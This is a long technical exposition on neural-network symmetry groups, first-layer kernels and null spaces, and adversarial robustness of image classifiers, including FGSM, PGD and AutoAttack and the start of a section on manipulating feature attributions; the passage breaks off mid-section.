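# Symmetry groups of neural networks and adversarial robustness: what a model ignores and where it breaks

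## Symmetry, invariance and adversarial perturbation: the basic ideas

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture, returns a score for each class, and predicts the class with the highest score. Training adjusts the weights until the predictions match a set of labelled examples. After training, some changes to a picture don't affect the scores, while others, sometimes too small for a person to notice, change the prediction.

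Geometric deep learning mostly deals with the harmless kind of change. In *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning*, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Bronstein (2025) describe it as a field that analyses networks by the geometric assumptions in their design, above all symmetry groups. Research on adversarial robustness deals with the harmful kind. Researchers look for the worst small change to an input and for ways to train networks that withstand it.

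### Groups, actions and orbits

Suppose a 2 × 2 image has a white pixel (1) in the top-left corner and black pixels (0) elsewhere. Written row by row, it is 1 0 / 0 0. A quarter turn anticlockwise moves the white pixel to the bottom-left corner and gives 0 0 / 1 0.

*Upside down, a cat's still a cat* (Keydana, 2023) explains that a square looks the same after exactly four rotations: by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. These rotations form a group, which is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them that meets four conditions. Combining two elements must give another element of the set (rotating by 270 degrees and then by 180 makes a full turn plus 90, which is the same as rotating by 90). When three elements are combined in a row, it must not matter which adjacent pair is combined first. One element must do nothing, like the rotation by 0. Every element must also have an inverse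 that undoes it, as 270 degrees undoes 90. The order in which two elements are combined can matter in a group, although it does not for these four rotations.

A group action is a rule for how each group element transforms an input, such that applying h and then g has the same effect as applying the single element gh. The four rotations act on our image by moving its pixels. They can also act on a list of four numbers by cyclically shifting the numbers one place per quarter turn. We use this second action below.

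*Recent developments in geometric machine learning* (Jegelka and Tahmasebi, 2025) defines the orbit of an input as the set of everything the group can turn it into. The orbit of the image 1 0 / 0 0 contains four images, one with the 1 in each corner. The orbit of the chequered image 1 0 / 0 1 contains two images, and the orbit of a uniformly grey image contains only that image.

A function f is invariant if f(gx) = f(x) for every input x and every g in the group. Average brightness is invariant to quarter turns, but the value of the top-left pixel is not. A function is equivariant if f(gx) = g f(x), which means the output transforms with the input. Squaring every pixel value is equivariant to quarter turns because the result is the same whether the squaring or the rotation comes first. Invariance is the special case of equivariance in which every g leaves the output unchanged. A classifier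 should normally be invariant to shifts of the picture, but a program that outlines an object needs to be equivariant because the outline has to move with the object.

Not every family of harmless changes is a group. *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021), the survey that set out the field's common framework, uses small distortions of an image as its standard counterexample. Many small distortions in a row make a large one, which can change what the picture shows. For such changes, the survey replaces exact invariance with a bound. The output may change by at most a constant times the size of the input times c(τ), where c(τ) measures how far the distortion τ is from an exact symmetry.

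### Building symmetry into a network

The simplest way to make a network respect a symmetry is data augmentation, which adds transformed copies of the training images. As Jegelka and Tahmasebi point out, this doesn't guarantee that the network will respect the symmetry on new inputs. Averaging the network's output over the whole orbit does guarantee invariance, but the computation required grows with the size of the group, and 50 items have about 3 × 10⁶⁴ permutations.

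The recipe in *Geometric Deep Learning* builds the symmetry into the layers instead. With two main layers it reads

f = A ∘ σ₂ ∘ B₂ ∘ P ∘ σ₁ ∘ B₁,

where the rightmost operation comes first. Each B is a linear equivariant layer. Each σ is a nonlinearity that treats every position alike, such as replacing negative values by zero. P is local pooling, which summarises small neighbourhoods and so coarsens the grid, and A is a final invariant step, such as an average or maximum over all positions. A chain of equivariant steps is itself equivariant, and the invariant step at the end makes the whole function invariant.

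The nonlinearities are essential. A linear function that is invariant to quarter turns must give all four pixels of our image the same weight, so it can depend only on their sum. Similarly, a linear classifier that is invariant to shifts of a full-size picture could use only the picture's average colour.

Convolution is the equivariant linear layer for shifts. It slides a small filter ψ over an image x and records at each position u how well the two match:

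(x ⋆ ψ)(u) = Σᵥ x(v) ψ(v − u).

If the image shifts by t, x(v − t) replaces x(v). Renaming the summation variable gives Σᵥ x(v) ψ(v − (u − t)), which is the old output at position u − t, so the output also shifts by t. This is exact except near the image's edges. If a network keeps only every second position to save computation, the smaller output shifts with the image only when the image moves by an even number of pixels.

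The same argument fails for rotations. Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, show that convolving a rotated image with a filter is the same as convolving the original image with the filter turned the other way, and then rotating the result. An ordinary network has no reason to contain that other filter. Their remedy, group convolution, applies every filter in all its orientations:

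(x ⋆ ψ)(g) = Σᵥ x(v) ψ(g⁻¹v),

where g now runs over the combinations of shifts and quarter turns, a group with the name p4. The output has one value for each position and orientation, so feature channels come in groups of four, as *Rotation Equivariant CNNs for Digital Pathology* (2018) describes for a network that classifies tissue images.

Rotating the 2 × 2 filter 5 2 / 0 1 anticlockwise by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees gives four versions. Multiplying each version pixel by pixel with the image 1 0 / 0 0 and adding up the products gives the list 5, 2, 1, 0. For the rotated image 0 0 / 1 0, the list is 0, 5, 2, 1. Rotating the image therefore shifts the list cyclically by one place, which is equivariance, but leaves its maximum at 5, which is invariance.

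On rotated handwritten digits, Cohen and Welling measured a test error of 5.03% for an ordinary convolutional network and 2.28% for a p4 network with about as many parameters. Taking the maximum over orientations after every layer, instead of only at the end, gave an error of 3.21%. Early invariance discards the relative orientation of features, which later layers could have used. *Transversal Pooling Neural Networks* (2026) still builds on the recipe, and cites a theorem that, for compact groups (which include all finite ones), the equivariant linear layers are exactly the generalised group convolutions.

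### Four meanings of "the symmetry of a network"

Researchers use this phrase and similar ones to mean four different things, and an argument about robustness can go wrong if it switches from one meaning to another.

A task symmetry is a transformation that leaves the correct answer unchanged, whatever any model does. A cat upside down is still a cat, but a 6 upside down is a 9, so a half turn is not a task symmetry of digit recognition. *Geometric Deep Learning* notes that mirror images of a tissue slide are equivalent, because the sample can lie either way up under the microscope, while mirroring a road sign may change its meaning.

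An architectural symmetry holds for every setting of the weights. For example, a p4 network that ends by pooling over positions and orientations is invariant to quarter turns before training, and no training data can remove this invariance, even if it does not suit the task.

An input symmetry is a transformation of the input that leaves a particular trained network's output unchanged. Every architectural invariance is an input symmetry, but training can add others. If all the weights on a corner pixel end up at zero, changing that pixel does not affect the output. More generally, a layer's output does not change when its input moves along a direction that the weight matrix sends to zero (the matrix's kernel). Cohen and Welling mention a finding that AlexNet, an image classifier, had learned features equivariant to flips, scaling and rotation without being designed to. An input symmetry that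 is not a task symmetry is a source of error, and attackers can exploit it with invariance-based adversarial examples.

A parameter symmetry, finally, transforms the weights and leaves the input alone. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, define the strict form: the network computes the same output as before for all inputs. Here is a network with two hidden neurons:

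h(x₁, x₂) = 2·max(0, x₁ − x₂) + 3·max(0, x₂).

At the input (3, 1), h returns 2·2 + 3·1 = 7. Swapping the two neurons, together with their weights, only reorders the sum. Multiplying the first neuron's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 turns the first term into 0.2·max(0, 10x₁ − 10x₂), which equals the old term everywhere. The weights change, but h stays the same at every input, including every slightly altered copy of (3, 1), so the two versions have the same adversarial examples and the same robustness.

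This argument depends on the strict definition of symmetry. Zhao and colleagues also discuss looser definitions, which require a change of weights to preserve only the loss (the measure of error that training minimises) or the outputs on a subset of data. Such a change can alter the network's function between the data points, where adversarial examples lie.

A parameter symmetry can also change an estimate of robustness without changing the robustness itself. A network's Lipschitz constant is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input, and one common way to bound it is to multiply the sizes of the layers' weight matrices. If a matrix's size is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, the rescaling in the example raises this product from about 6.2 to about 42.6, which loosens the bound although the Lipschitz constant stays the same.

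### Adversarial perturbations and what robustness means

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make the model err. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives the usual formal definition. For an input x that the classifier gets right, an adversarial example is a valid input z, within distance ε of x, that the classifier puts in a different class.

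The definition assumes that the correct answer stays the same within distance ε, which is reasonable only when ε is small. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) notes that an attacker allowed to change each pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture into uniform grey.

The distance is usually a norm of the difference z − x. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the ℓ₂ norm is the Euclidean length. A network has norm-bounded robustness at x if its prediction stays correct for every perturbation of size at most ε. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual ℓ∞ limit is 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps. Spatial robustness means that the prediction stays correct under every rotation, shift or similar transformation in a stated range. Both fit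 the framework of Mądry and colleagues, which starts by specifying the set S of changes the attacker can make. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly under every change in S.

The two sets can share almost no images. A quarter turn of the image 1 0 / 0 0 changes two pixels by the full range from black to white, far outside any ordinary ε. A network that is exactly invariant to quarter turns gives the same output on all four rotations of this image, even though they are far apart. That invariance alone does not determine the network's output within 8/255 of any of them, or under a rotation by 10 degrees, which is not in the group.

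### Attacks, and why a weak one misleads

Nobody can try every perturbation in S, so researchers estimate robust accuracy by attacking the network. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, does so in one step:

z = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL),

where L is the loss on the correct label and ∇ₓL is its gradient with respect to the pixels. Each pixel moves by ε in whichever direction raises the loss.

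In a linear model, many small pixel changes can add up to a large change in the score. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average magnitude m. Moving every pixel value by ε in the worst direction changes the score by εmn, so the effect grows with n even when ε stays fixed. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel. If the weights have equal magnitude, the typical effect is only εm√n, which is about 55 times smaller for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. A network can therefore withstand random noise and still fail badly under attack. In one test by Goodfellow and colleagues, FGSM raised a linear classifier's error in telling 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%.

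They also argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they, too, are close to linear around each input, but this explanation has not held up well. Tests in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an input and its FGSM-perturbed version lie in different linear regions of the network, and that the function is less linear in the FGSM direction than in random ones. FGSM still works as an attack, but a single straight step can miss on a curved function.

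Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead. After each step, it moves the image back to the nearest point within the allowed set, and it often starts from a random point there. Mądry and colleagues attacked the same CIFAR-10 network in several ways. Its accuracy was 87.3% on unaltered images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% with 20. Testing with FGSM alone would therefore have overstated the network's robust accuracy by at least ten percentage points. A failed attack doesn't prove that no adversarial example exists, so any robust accuracy measured this way is an upper limit on the true one.

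PGD can fail as well. When a network gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the usual loss rounds to zero in computer arithmetic, so the attack has no direction to follow. Multiplying all the class scores by a large constant produces this effect without changing any predictions. Croce and Hein divided the scores of a published defence by a constant, and PGD, which had been ineffective, then gave a much more accurate estimate of its robustness. They also designed a loss that is invariant to shifting and rescaling the scores.

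Their test suite, AutoAttack, combines two versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically with two other attacks, one of which needs no gradients. They ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, robust accuracy was below the published figure, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for a new defence, not as the strongest attack possible. A claim that a symmetric architecture resists attack needs at least this much testing.

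The main defence to survive such testing is adversarial training. At each step one attacks the current network and then trains it on the resulting images, so that the weights θ approach a solution of

min over θ of the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y),

where y is the correct label, the maximum is over perturbations δ in S and the average is over the data. A weak attack does harm here too: with large ε, Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM examples had no robustness against PGD.

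Adversarial training has improved since, but the resulting models are still far from fully robust. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists ten CIFAR-10 models from the public leaderboard RobustBench with robust accuracies from 43.21% to 70.69% at 8/255. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports a lower maximum of 64% and finds that robust models are 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary models of the same architecture.

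A linear classifier with two classes ignores every input change orthogonal to its weight vector, and the signs of the same vector's entries give the most damaging ℓ∞ perturbation. A deep network has no single weight vector, and its response to a change depends on the input, so it is less clear whether knowing which changes it ignores also tells us which changes break it.

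## Calculating a network's symmetries from its weights

Most networks first multiply the input by a weight matrix, and no later layer can recover what that matrix discards. Some input symmetries of a trained network can therefore be calculated from that matrix using linear algebra, without running the network on any data. Simpson, Costanza and colleagues worked out the resulting groups in *Algebraic Adversarial Attacks on Integrated Gradients* (2024) and extended them to convolutional and graph networks in *Algebraic Adversarial Attacks on Explainability Models* (2025). They wanted to change the explanation of a prediction without changing the prediction, but the groups are also relevant to robustness.

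### Two groups from one matrix

Write the network as F(x) = f(Wx + b). The input x has n values, W and b are the weight matrix and bias of the first layer, and f stands for everything that follows, including the first nonlinearity. Take three pixels and two neurons, with

W = 1 0 1 / 0 1 1.

The first neuron adds pixels 1 and 3, and the second adds pixels 2 and 3. For x = (0.2, 0.3, 0.6), Wx = (0.8, 0.9).

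The kernel of W is the set of vectors v with Wv = 0, which here are the multiples of u = (1, 1, −1). Brightening the first two pixels and darkening the third by the same amount doesn't change either sum. For example, x + 0.2u = (0.4, 0.5, 0.4) again gives (0.8, 0.9), so the output F is the same for any f. The kernel vectors form a group under addition, and this group acts on inputs by translation.

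The second group consists of the invertible matrices g with Wg = W. It is the stabiliser of W, and Simpson and colleagues write it P_W. If g and h both satisfy the condition, then so does gh, because Wgh = Wh = W. Multiplying Wg = W by g⁻¹ on the right shows that the inverse satisfies it too. One member of the group is

g = 2 0 0 / 1 1 0 / −1 0 1.

It also sends x to (0.4, 0.5, 0.4). In general it adds x₁u, which depends on the input, whereas a translation adds the same vector to every input.

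The Lie algebra of P_W, the vector space of its infinitesimal transformations, gives a systematic way to find such matrices. A matrix A belongs to it if exp(tA) = I + tA + t²A²/2 + … lies in the group for every number t. Differentiating W exp(tA) = W at t = 0 gives WA = 0. Conversely, if WA = 0, every term of W exp(tA) after the first vanishes, leaving W. The condition on A is therefore linear and requires each column of A to lie in the kernel of W.

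The simplest solutions are A = u cᵀ, with u in the kernel and c any vector at all. Since A² = (c·u)A, the series adds up to

exp(tA) = I + [(exp(t c·u) − 1) / (c·u)] u cᵀ,

or to I + t u cᵀ if c·u = 0. With c = (1, 0, 0) and t = ln 2, the result is the matrix g above.

An adversarial perturbation must also be small. Simpson and colleagues use the series to show that ‖exp(tA) − I‖ is at most exp(|t|‖A‖) − 1. Multiplying by ‖x‖ bounds the change in the input, which stays within ε if

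|t| ≤ log(1 + ε/‖x‖) / ‖A‖.

Here ‖x‖ is the largest absolute pixel value and ‖A‖ is the largest sum of absolute values along a row of A. In the example, ‖A‖ = 1 and ‖x‖ = 0.6. For ε = 0.06, the bound allows t up to log 1.1, or about 0.095. Each pixel then changes by 0.02, a third of the permitted amount, so the bound is safe but not tight. Adding 0.06u changes the image by the full permitted amount and doesn't require computing an exponential.

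The two papers apply g to inputs differently, which matters when implementing the method. The 2024 paper moves inputs by the transpose of g, so it requires Aw = 0 for every w in the row space. The 2025 paper moves inputs by g itself but keeps the same condition on A. The matrix A = c uᵀ, with c = (1, 0, 0), meets that condition, but at t = ln 2 its exponential sends x to (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), where W returns (0.7, 0.9) instead of (0.8, 0.9). Transposing A fixes this. Some elements of P_W with positive determinant, such as a matrix that multiplies two kernel directions by −1 and −2, require a product of several exponentials, although both papers state that single exponentials give every such element.

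### The matrices reach no new inputs

P_W looks much larger than the kernel. If W has rank r, the kernel has n − r dimensions, and each of the n columns of A can be any kernel vector, so P_W has n(n − r) dimensions. Simpson and colleagues trained a network with 16 first-layer neurons on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images with 28 × 28 = 784 pixels each. If the 16 rows of W are independent, the kernel has 784 − 16 = 768 dimensions and P_W has 784 × 768 = 602,112.

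However, W(gx − x) = Wgx − Wx = 0, so gx − x lies in the kernel for every g in P_W. Adding a kernel vector to x can therefore reach any input that a matrix in P_W can reach. The orbit of x under both groups together is x + ker W, which has 768 dimensions. The matrices alone also cover this whole set, unless x lies in the kernel. For any v in ker W, the matrix I + v cᵀ sends x to x + v, where c is a vector in the row space with c·x = 1. The remaining 601,344 dimensions of P_W consist of matrices that leave this image unchanged.

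Changing one image, then, doesn't require the matrices. They are useful when a single transformation has to act on several points at once, as in proofs about explanations that compare an input with a reference point.

Some points in x + ker W are also not valid images. At x = (0, 0.5, 0), adding a positive multiple of u makes the third pixel negative, and subtracting one makes the first pixel negative, so no other valid input shares this orbit. MNIST digits have many pure black pixels, and adding a kernel vector that darkens any of them gives an invalid image. Storing the changed image in 256 brightness levels also rounds the kernel vector, so the invariance usually holds only approximately.

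### A rotation that does not preserve W

For some of their results, Simpson and colleagues need members of P_W that preserve lengths. In Proposition 4.5, they construct these from the matrix ½(xyᵀ − yxᵀ), whose exponential is a rotation in the plane of x and y. The construction requires only that y lie in the kernel.

That condition is too weak. Unless a rotation is a whole number of full turns, the differences gz − z fill the whole plane of rotation. If Wg = W, then W sends them all to zero, so x and y must both lie in its kernel. In the three-pixel example, take x = (1, −1, 0) and let y be a multiple of u, which is perpendicular to x. With y scaled to give a quarter turn, the rotation takes x to a multiple of u, and the first layer's response changes from (1, −1) to (0, 0). The transposed convention has the same problem, since the transpose of a rotation is the same rotation backwards.

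The construction works when both vectors are in the kernel. The rotation then changes only the part of the input that lies in the kernel. This requires a kernel of at least two dimensions, so the three-pixel network has no such rotation.

Algorithm 1 in the same paper has the same fault, because it uses the input image as x. The rotated image has the form ax + bs, where s is a sum of kernel vectors, so the first layer returns a·Wx instead of Wx. For x = (0.2, 0.3, 0.6), s = u and ε = 0.06, a is about 0.992, and the response changes from (0.8, 0.9) to (0.794, 0.893). A change this small often won't change the predicted class, so the error is easy to miss, but the rotation isn't an exact symmetry. Algorithm 2 is exact because it adds a multiple of a kernel vector. The MNIST experiment also adds kernel vectors, so the fault doesn't affect it.

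### Where the fragile directions are

By the chain rule, the gradient of any class score, or of the loss, with respect to the input is

∇F(x) = Wᵀ∇f(Wx + b).

This is a combination of the rows of W, so it lies in the row space, perpendicular to the kernel. The two groups describe directions that have no effect on the output, so they don't include the directions that break the network.

The same holds for changes of any size. Any perturbation δ is the sum of a part in the kernel of W and a part in its row space. The kernel part does not affect W(x + δ), so only the row-space part can change the prediction. The shortest adversarial perturbation in the ℓ₂ norm therefore has no kernel part, since removing it would shorten the perturbation without changing its effect.

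Under the ℓ∞ norm, a kernel part can help the attacker by spreading a large change to one pixel over several. Suppose the gradient is (1, 1, 2). FGSM, the one-step attack that moves every pixel by ε, then uses the perturbation ε(1, 1, 1), whose kernel part is (ε/3)u. Without that part, the perturbation would be ε(2/3, 2/3, 4/3), which has the same effect on the neurons but changes the third pixel by more than ε.

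Knowing the kernel narrows the search from 784 dimensions to 16 in the MNIST network, but the group doesn't determine which of those 16 is the most dangerous. For any invertible matrix M, MWg = MW exactly when Wg = W, so the first layers W and MW have the same kernel and the same stabiliser, even though M can stretch some directions a thousandfold. The singular values of a matrix measure this stretching along a set of perpendicular input directions. For our W they are √3 along (1, 1, 2), 1 along (1, −1, 0) and 0 along u.

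Later layers matter as much as the first for robustness. Suppose two classifiers share this W and predict class 1 when the sum of the two neurons exceeds a threshold, 0.5 in the first classifier and 1.6 in the second. At x = (0.2, 0.3, 0.6) the sum is 1.7. The gradient of the sum is (1, 1, 2), with length √6, so the distance to the decision boundary is 1.2/√6 ≈ 0.49 for the first classifier and 0.1/√6 ≈ 0.04 for the second. Changing the first classifier's prediction therefore takes a perturbation twelve times as large, even though the two have identical first-layer symmetry groups.

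### When the kernel is trivial

If W has rank n, its kernel contains only the zero vector, and Simpson and colleagues prove that P_W then contains only the identity. W can have rank n only if the first layer has at least n neurons, so with fewer neurons its kernel is always nonzero. All three of their test networks, including the one for MNIST, have fewer than n. The network trained on breast cancer measurements has 30 inputs and 16 first-layer neurons, and the one trained on network traffic has 20 inputs and 8 first-layer neurons. If W has full rank, its kernel has 14 dimensions in the first of these two networks and 12 in the second.

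Simpson and colleagues point out that a convolution is also a linear map, and so has a kernel and a stabiliser, but they do not check whether the kernel contains anything besides zero. The first layer of a convolutional network usually outputs more values than it takes in. In ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, it turns a 224 × 224 colour image, with 150,528 values, into 64 maps of 112 × 112, with 802,816 values. In ConvNeXt, a later design, it turns each 4 × 4 colour patch, with 48 values, into 96 or more. With these sizes, the kernel could contain only zero, and whether it does depends on the trained filters.

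A pattern is in the kernel of a convolution only if every filter maps it to zero. In one dimension, the filter (1, −1) maps a constant signal to zero, and (1, 1) does the same to a signal that alternates between +1 and −1, but no nonzero signal gives zero under both filters, ignoring the edges. If each of a network's 64 filters summed to zero in every colour channel, uniform brightness would be in the kernel, except near the edges. Such a coincidence is possible, but finding it would require checking the weights.

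Neither group includes the shifts that people design convolutional networks to handle. Shifting the picture also shifts the first layer's output, whereas a member of P_W must leave that output unchanged. The quarter turns of a p4 network are also in neither group, because the network's invariance to them comes from pooling after the first layer. A network can therefore have symmetries even if its first-layer group is trivial.

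Vision transformers are more varied. They cut the image into square patches and multiply each patch by the same matrix, the patch embedding, before anything else happens. Liu, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Approximate Nullspace Augmented Finetuning for Robust Vision Transformers*, computed the kernel of this matrix for eight pretrained models:

| Model | Patch size | Values per patch | Embedding length | Kernel dimension |
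|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-tiny | 16 × 16 | 768 | 192 | 576 |
| ViT-small | 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 384 | 2,688 |
| ViT-small | 16 × 16 | 768 | 384 | 384 |
| ViT-base | 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 768 | 2,304 |
| ViT-base | 16 × 16 | 768 | 768 | 2 |
| ViT-base | 8 × 8 | 192 | 768 | 0 |
| ViT-large | 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| ViT-large | 16 × 16 | 768 | 1,024 | 0 |

A 224 × 224 image has 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels, so the kernel of the smaller ViT-small covers half of all input dimensions. In every row except ViT-base with 16 × 16 patches, the kernel is as small as the matrix's shape allows. The ViT-base matrix is square and could have full rank, but its computed rank is two less. The computed rank depends on the threshold below which a singular value counts as zero, so the matrix may shrink the two extra kernel directions almost to zero rather than exactly to zero.

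Liu and colleagues suggest that the kernel may help explain why vision transformers are robust, but their own figures give this little support. ViT-small has a larger kernel than ViT-base at both patch sizes the models share, yet its accuracy under FGSM was 13.8%, against 25.7% for ViT-base. The models also differ in size, so this one comparison isn't conclusive, but it fits the argument above that the kernel does not determine fragility.

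### Beyond the first layer

A network can treat many inputs alike even when its first-layer kernel is trivial. Take again the two-neuron network

h(x₁, x₂) = 2·max(0, x₁ − x₂) + 3·max(0, x₂).

Its first-layer matrix, with rows (1, −1) and (0, 1), is invertible, so both groups are trivial. Even so, h equals 7 at (3, 1), (3.5, 0) and (2, 7/3), and everywhere on the path that joins them, which bends at (7/3, 7/3).

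One can find such directions using the Jacobian J(x), the matrix of partial derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. For h at (3, 1), the Jacobian is the row (2, 1), and its kernel consists of the multiples of (1, −2). Moving in that direction to (3.5, 0) keeps h at 7. Moving the same distance again, to (4, −1), gives h = 10, because the second neuron switches off along the way and the Jacobian changes. *Task-Induced Riemannian Metrics for Vision Transformer Feature Spaces* (2026) assigns each direction v the length ‖Jv‖, which is zero on the kernel of J. This length is a first-order quantity, so it describes infinitesimal changes rather than steps of a given size.

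*Null Space Properties of Neural Networks with Applications to Image Steganography* (2024) defines the null space of a nonlinear map as the set of vectors that one can add to any input without changing the output. For h, this set contains only zero, even though all inputs on the bent line give the same output. A vector v in the set must satisfy 2v₁ + v₂ = 0 because of the inputs where x₁ > x₂ > 0, and v₂ = 0 because of those where x₂ is positive and larger than x₁, so both of its components are zero.

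### Following the level sets

The alternative is to update the direction at every point. *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks I* (2022) does this with null curves, whose velocity always lies in the kernel of the Jacobian at the current point. If the Jacobian has full rank everywhere, the inputs with a given output form a smooth surface, and the null curves starting at one input reach exactly the connected piece of the surface containing that input. *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks II* (2021) gives an example where these pieces are curved lines, so they cannot be translates of a kernel.

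*A singular Riemannian Geometry Approach to Deep Neural Networks III* (Benfenati and Marta, 2024) extends the theory to convolutional, residual and ReLU layers. For an MNIST classifier with ten outputs, each piece has 784 − 10 = 774 dimensions. Branching along every null direction to map a piece would produce 2⁷⁷⁴⁰ points after ten steps, so the paper uses a random walk instead.

*Unveiling Transformer Perception by Exploring Input Manifolds* (Benfenati, Ferrara and colleagues, 2024) applies such a walk to transformers. Its algorithm SiMEC computes the matrix JᵀJ at the current input, picks a random eigenvector with eigenvalue zero, takes a straight step along it and repeats. A companion algorithm, SiMExp, picks eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues, which changes the output. Computing the eigenvalues takes on the order of n³ operations per step.

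SiMEC moves in straight steps, so it drifts off a level set that is curved. For example, the level sets of F(x₁, x₂) = x₁² + x₂² are circles. At (1, 0) the largest eigenvalue of JᵀJ is 4, where J is the Jacobian of F. SiMEC's default step size is one divided by the square root of this eigenvalue, or 0.5, which takes it to (1, 0.5). F rises from 1 to 1.25, even though the step follows a direction in the null space of the Jacobian at (1, 0). Benfenati and colleagues therefore recommend small steps, though this means taking more of them. Even many steps only sample the level set and don't prove anything about the inputs between the samples.

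The circles in this example are orbits of the rotation group. For a typical trained network, nobody knows a comparable group in advance. Every level set of F is an orbit of the group of all invertible maps that leave F unchanged, but describing that group is no easier than describing the level sets. P_W is useful because we can calculate it from W without knowing anything about f.

Staying on a level set is also a stricter condition than robustness requires. All outputs must remain exactly the same, while a prediction stays correct as long as the right class has the highest output. The inputs with the same predicted class as a given MNIST image usually fill a region with all 784 dimensions. Robustness depends on the distance to the edge of that region, and finding that distance requires leaving the level set.

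Tron, Couellan and Puechmorel (2022), in *Canonical foliations of neural networks*, study how to change a network's predictions efficiently by changing its input. They measure an input change v by vᵀGv, where G is the Fisher information matrix of the predicted class probabilities with respect to the input. For small v, half of this quantity approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much the probabilities before and after the change differ. The kernel of G divides the input space into surfaces, called leaves, on which the probabilities stay constant. Since the probabilities sum to one, the rank of G is less than the number of classes. MNIST has ten classes and 784 input pixels, so the rank is at most nine and the kernel has at least 775 dimensions. Benfenati and Marta get 774 because they count ten independent outputs.

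For a given small ℓ₂ length, the most damaging direction to first order is the eigenvector of G with the largest eigenvalue. It is perpendicular to the leaf, just as the gradient is perpendicular to the kernel of W. *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric* (2018) had already proposed this attack and proved that its direction always lies outside the kernel. Because the leaves bend, Tron and colleagues add a second step and recompute the direction before taking it. They tested this on 5,000 random points with a small network that computes XOR (whether exactly one of two inputs is 1). The second step raised the share of successful attacks by about half a percentage point at best over the whole input square, and by almost one point near the centre, where the leaves bend most. Two steps also did better than one on MNIST.

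This is good evidence that curvature matters to an attacker, but weaker evidence that an attacker needs to know the leaves, because PGD also recomputes its direction after every step, and Tron and colleagues compared their attack only with the one-step version.

The Jacobian is zero at a point near the centre of the XOR square. Its kernel there is the entire plane, so no change to the input affects the output to first order, but the decision boundaries pass close by. A large kernel at a point can therefore coincide with poor robustness there.

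### Approximate null spaces of transformers

For the inner layers of a transformer, exact calculation is impractical. *SiNGER* (2025) points out that singular value decomposition, the usual method for finding a null space, does not directly apply to a transformer block because attention and activation functions make the block nonlinear, so it uses a linear approximation of the block. Liu and colleagues give conditions under which all attention heads in a layer would exactly ignore some nonzero change. But a standard block also adds its input to the heads' output, so the change still reaches the next layer.

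Liu and colleagues search for a vector v that they can add to the patch embeddings of every image with little effect on the class scores. They minimise the average change in the scores minus λ log‖v‖, and the second term stops v from shrinking to zero. For ViT-small and ViT-base with 32 × 32 patches, they found vectors of various lengths that changed few predictions. Adding the same vectors with their entries shuffled, which preserves their length, degraded the predictions significantly, so the effect depends on direction as well as length.

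They call v a member of the ε-approximate null space if it changes the predicted probabilities by at most ε on average. This is much weaker than a symmetry, because an average can hide large changes on particular images, and an attacker can choose those images. The set is also not a group. In tests with 100 such vectors, weighted averages of two members and scaled-down members stayed within the tolerance, but a real kernel contains every multiple of its vectors, however large.

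Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned models on images with this noise added to enlarge the approximate null space. After one pass through ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, ViT-small's accuracy on unaltered images rose from 74.2% to 77.5%. Its accuracy rose from 13.8% to 26.0% under FGSM, and from 4.6% to 9.4% under the stronger Carlini–Wagner attack. As the noise grew without exceeding the tolerance, robustness rose too, which they read as support for a link between the two.

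Their control experiment limits this conclusion, because fine-tuning with random noise raised accuracy under FGSM to 23.2%, so about three quarters of the gain did not depend on the null space. Adversarial training with PGD reached 39.4%, but only 70.5% on unaltered images. The evaluation did not test the models against PGD or AutoAttack, so the true robust accuracy of the fine-tuned models may be lower than their accuracy under FGSM. On a ViT-base that had already undergone a form of adversarial training, adding the null-space noise raised accuracy under FGSM only from 48.8% to 49.0%.

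## Using exact symmetries to change a model's explanation

Feature attribution methods explain a prediction by scoring how much each input value contributed to it. A doctor might use the scores to see which part of a scan led a network to predict a tumour. If two scans look alike and get the same prediction but very different scores, the doctor can't rely on the explanation. Simpson and colleagues looked for such pairs using the kernel of a network's first weight matrix W, because adding a kernel vector to an input leaves the output exactly the same.

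### Four attribution methods

The simplest attribution is the gradient of the class score, ∇F(x), which measures how fast the score changes with each input value. The gradient can be zero even for an input that matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although increasing x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

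Their method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from a reference input x′, the baseline, to x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂ᵢF(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt.

In the example, the average slope between 0 and 2 is ½, so the attribution is 2 · ½ = 1. In general, the attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. For images, the baseline x′ is often a black image.

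SmoothGrad averages the gradient over m noisy copies of the input:

SG(x) = (1/m) Σⱼ ∇F(x + aⱼ),

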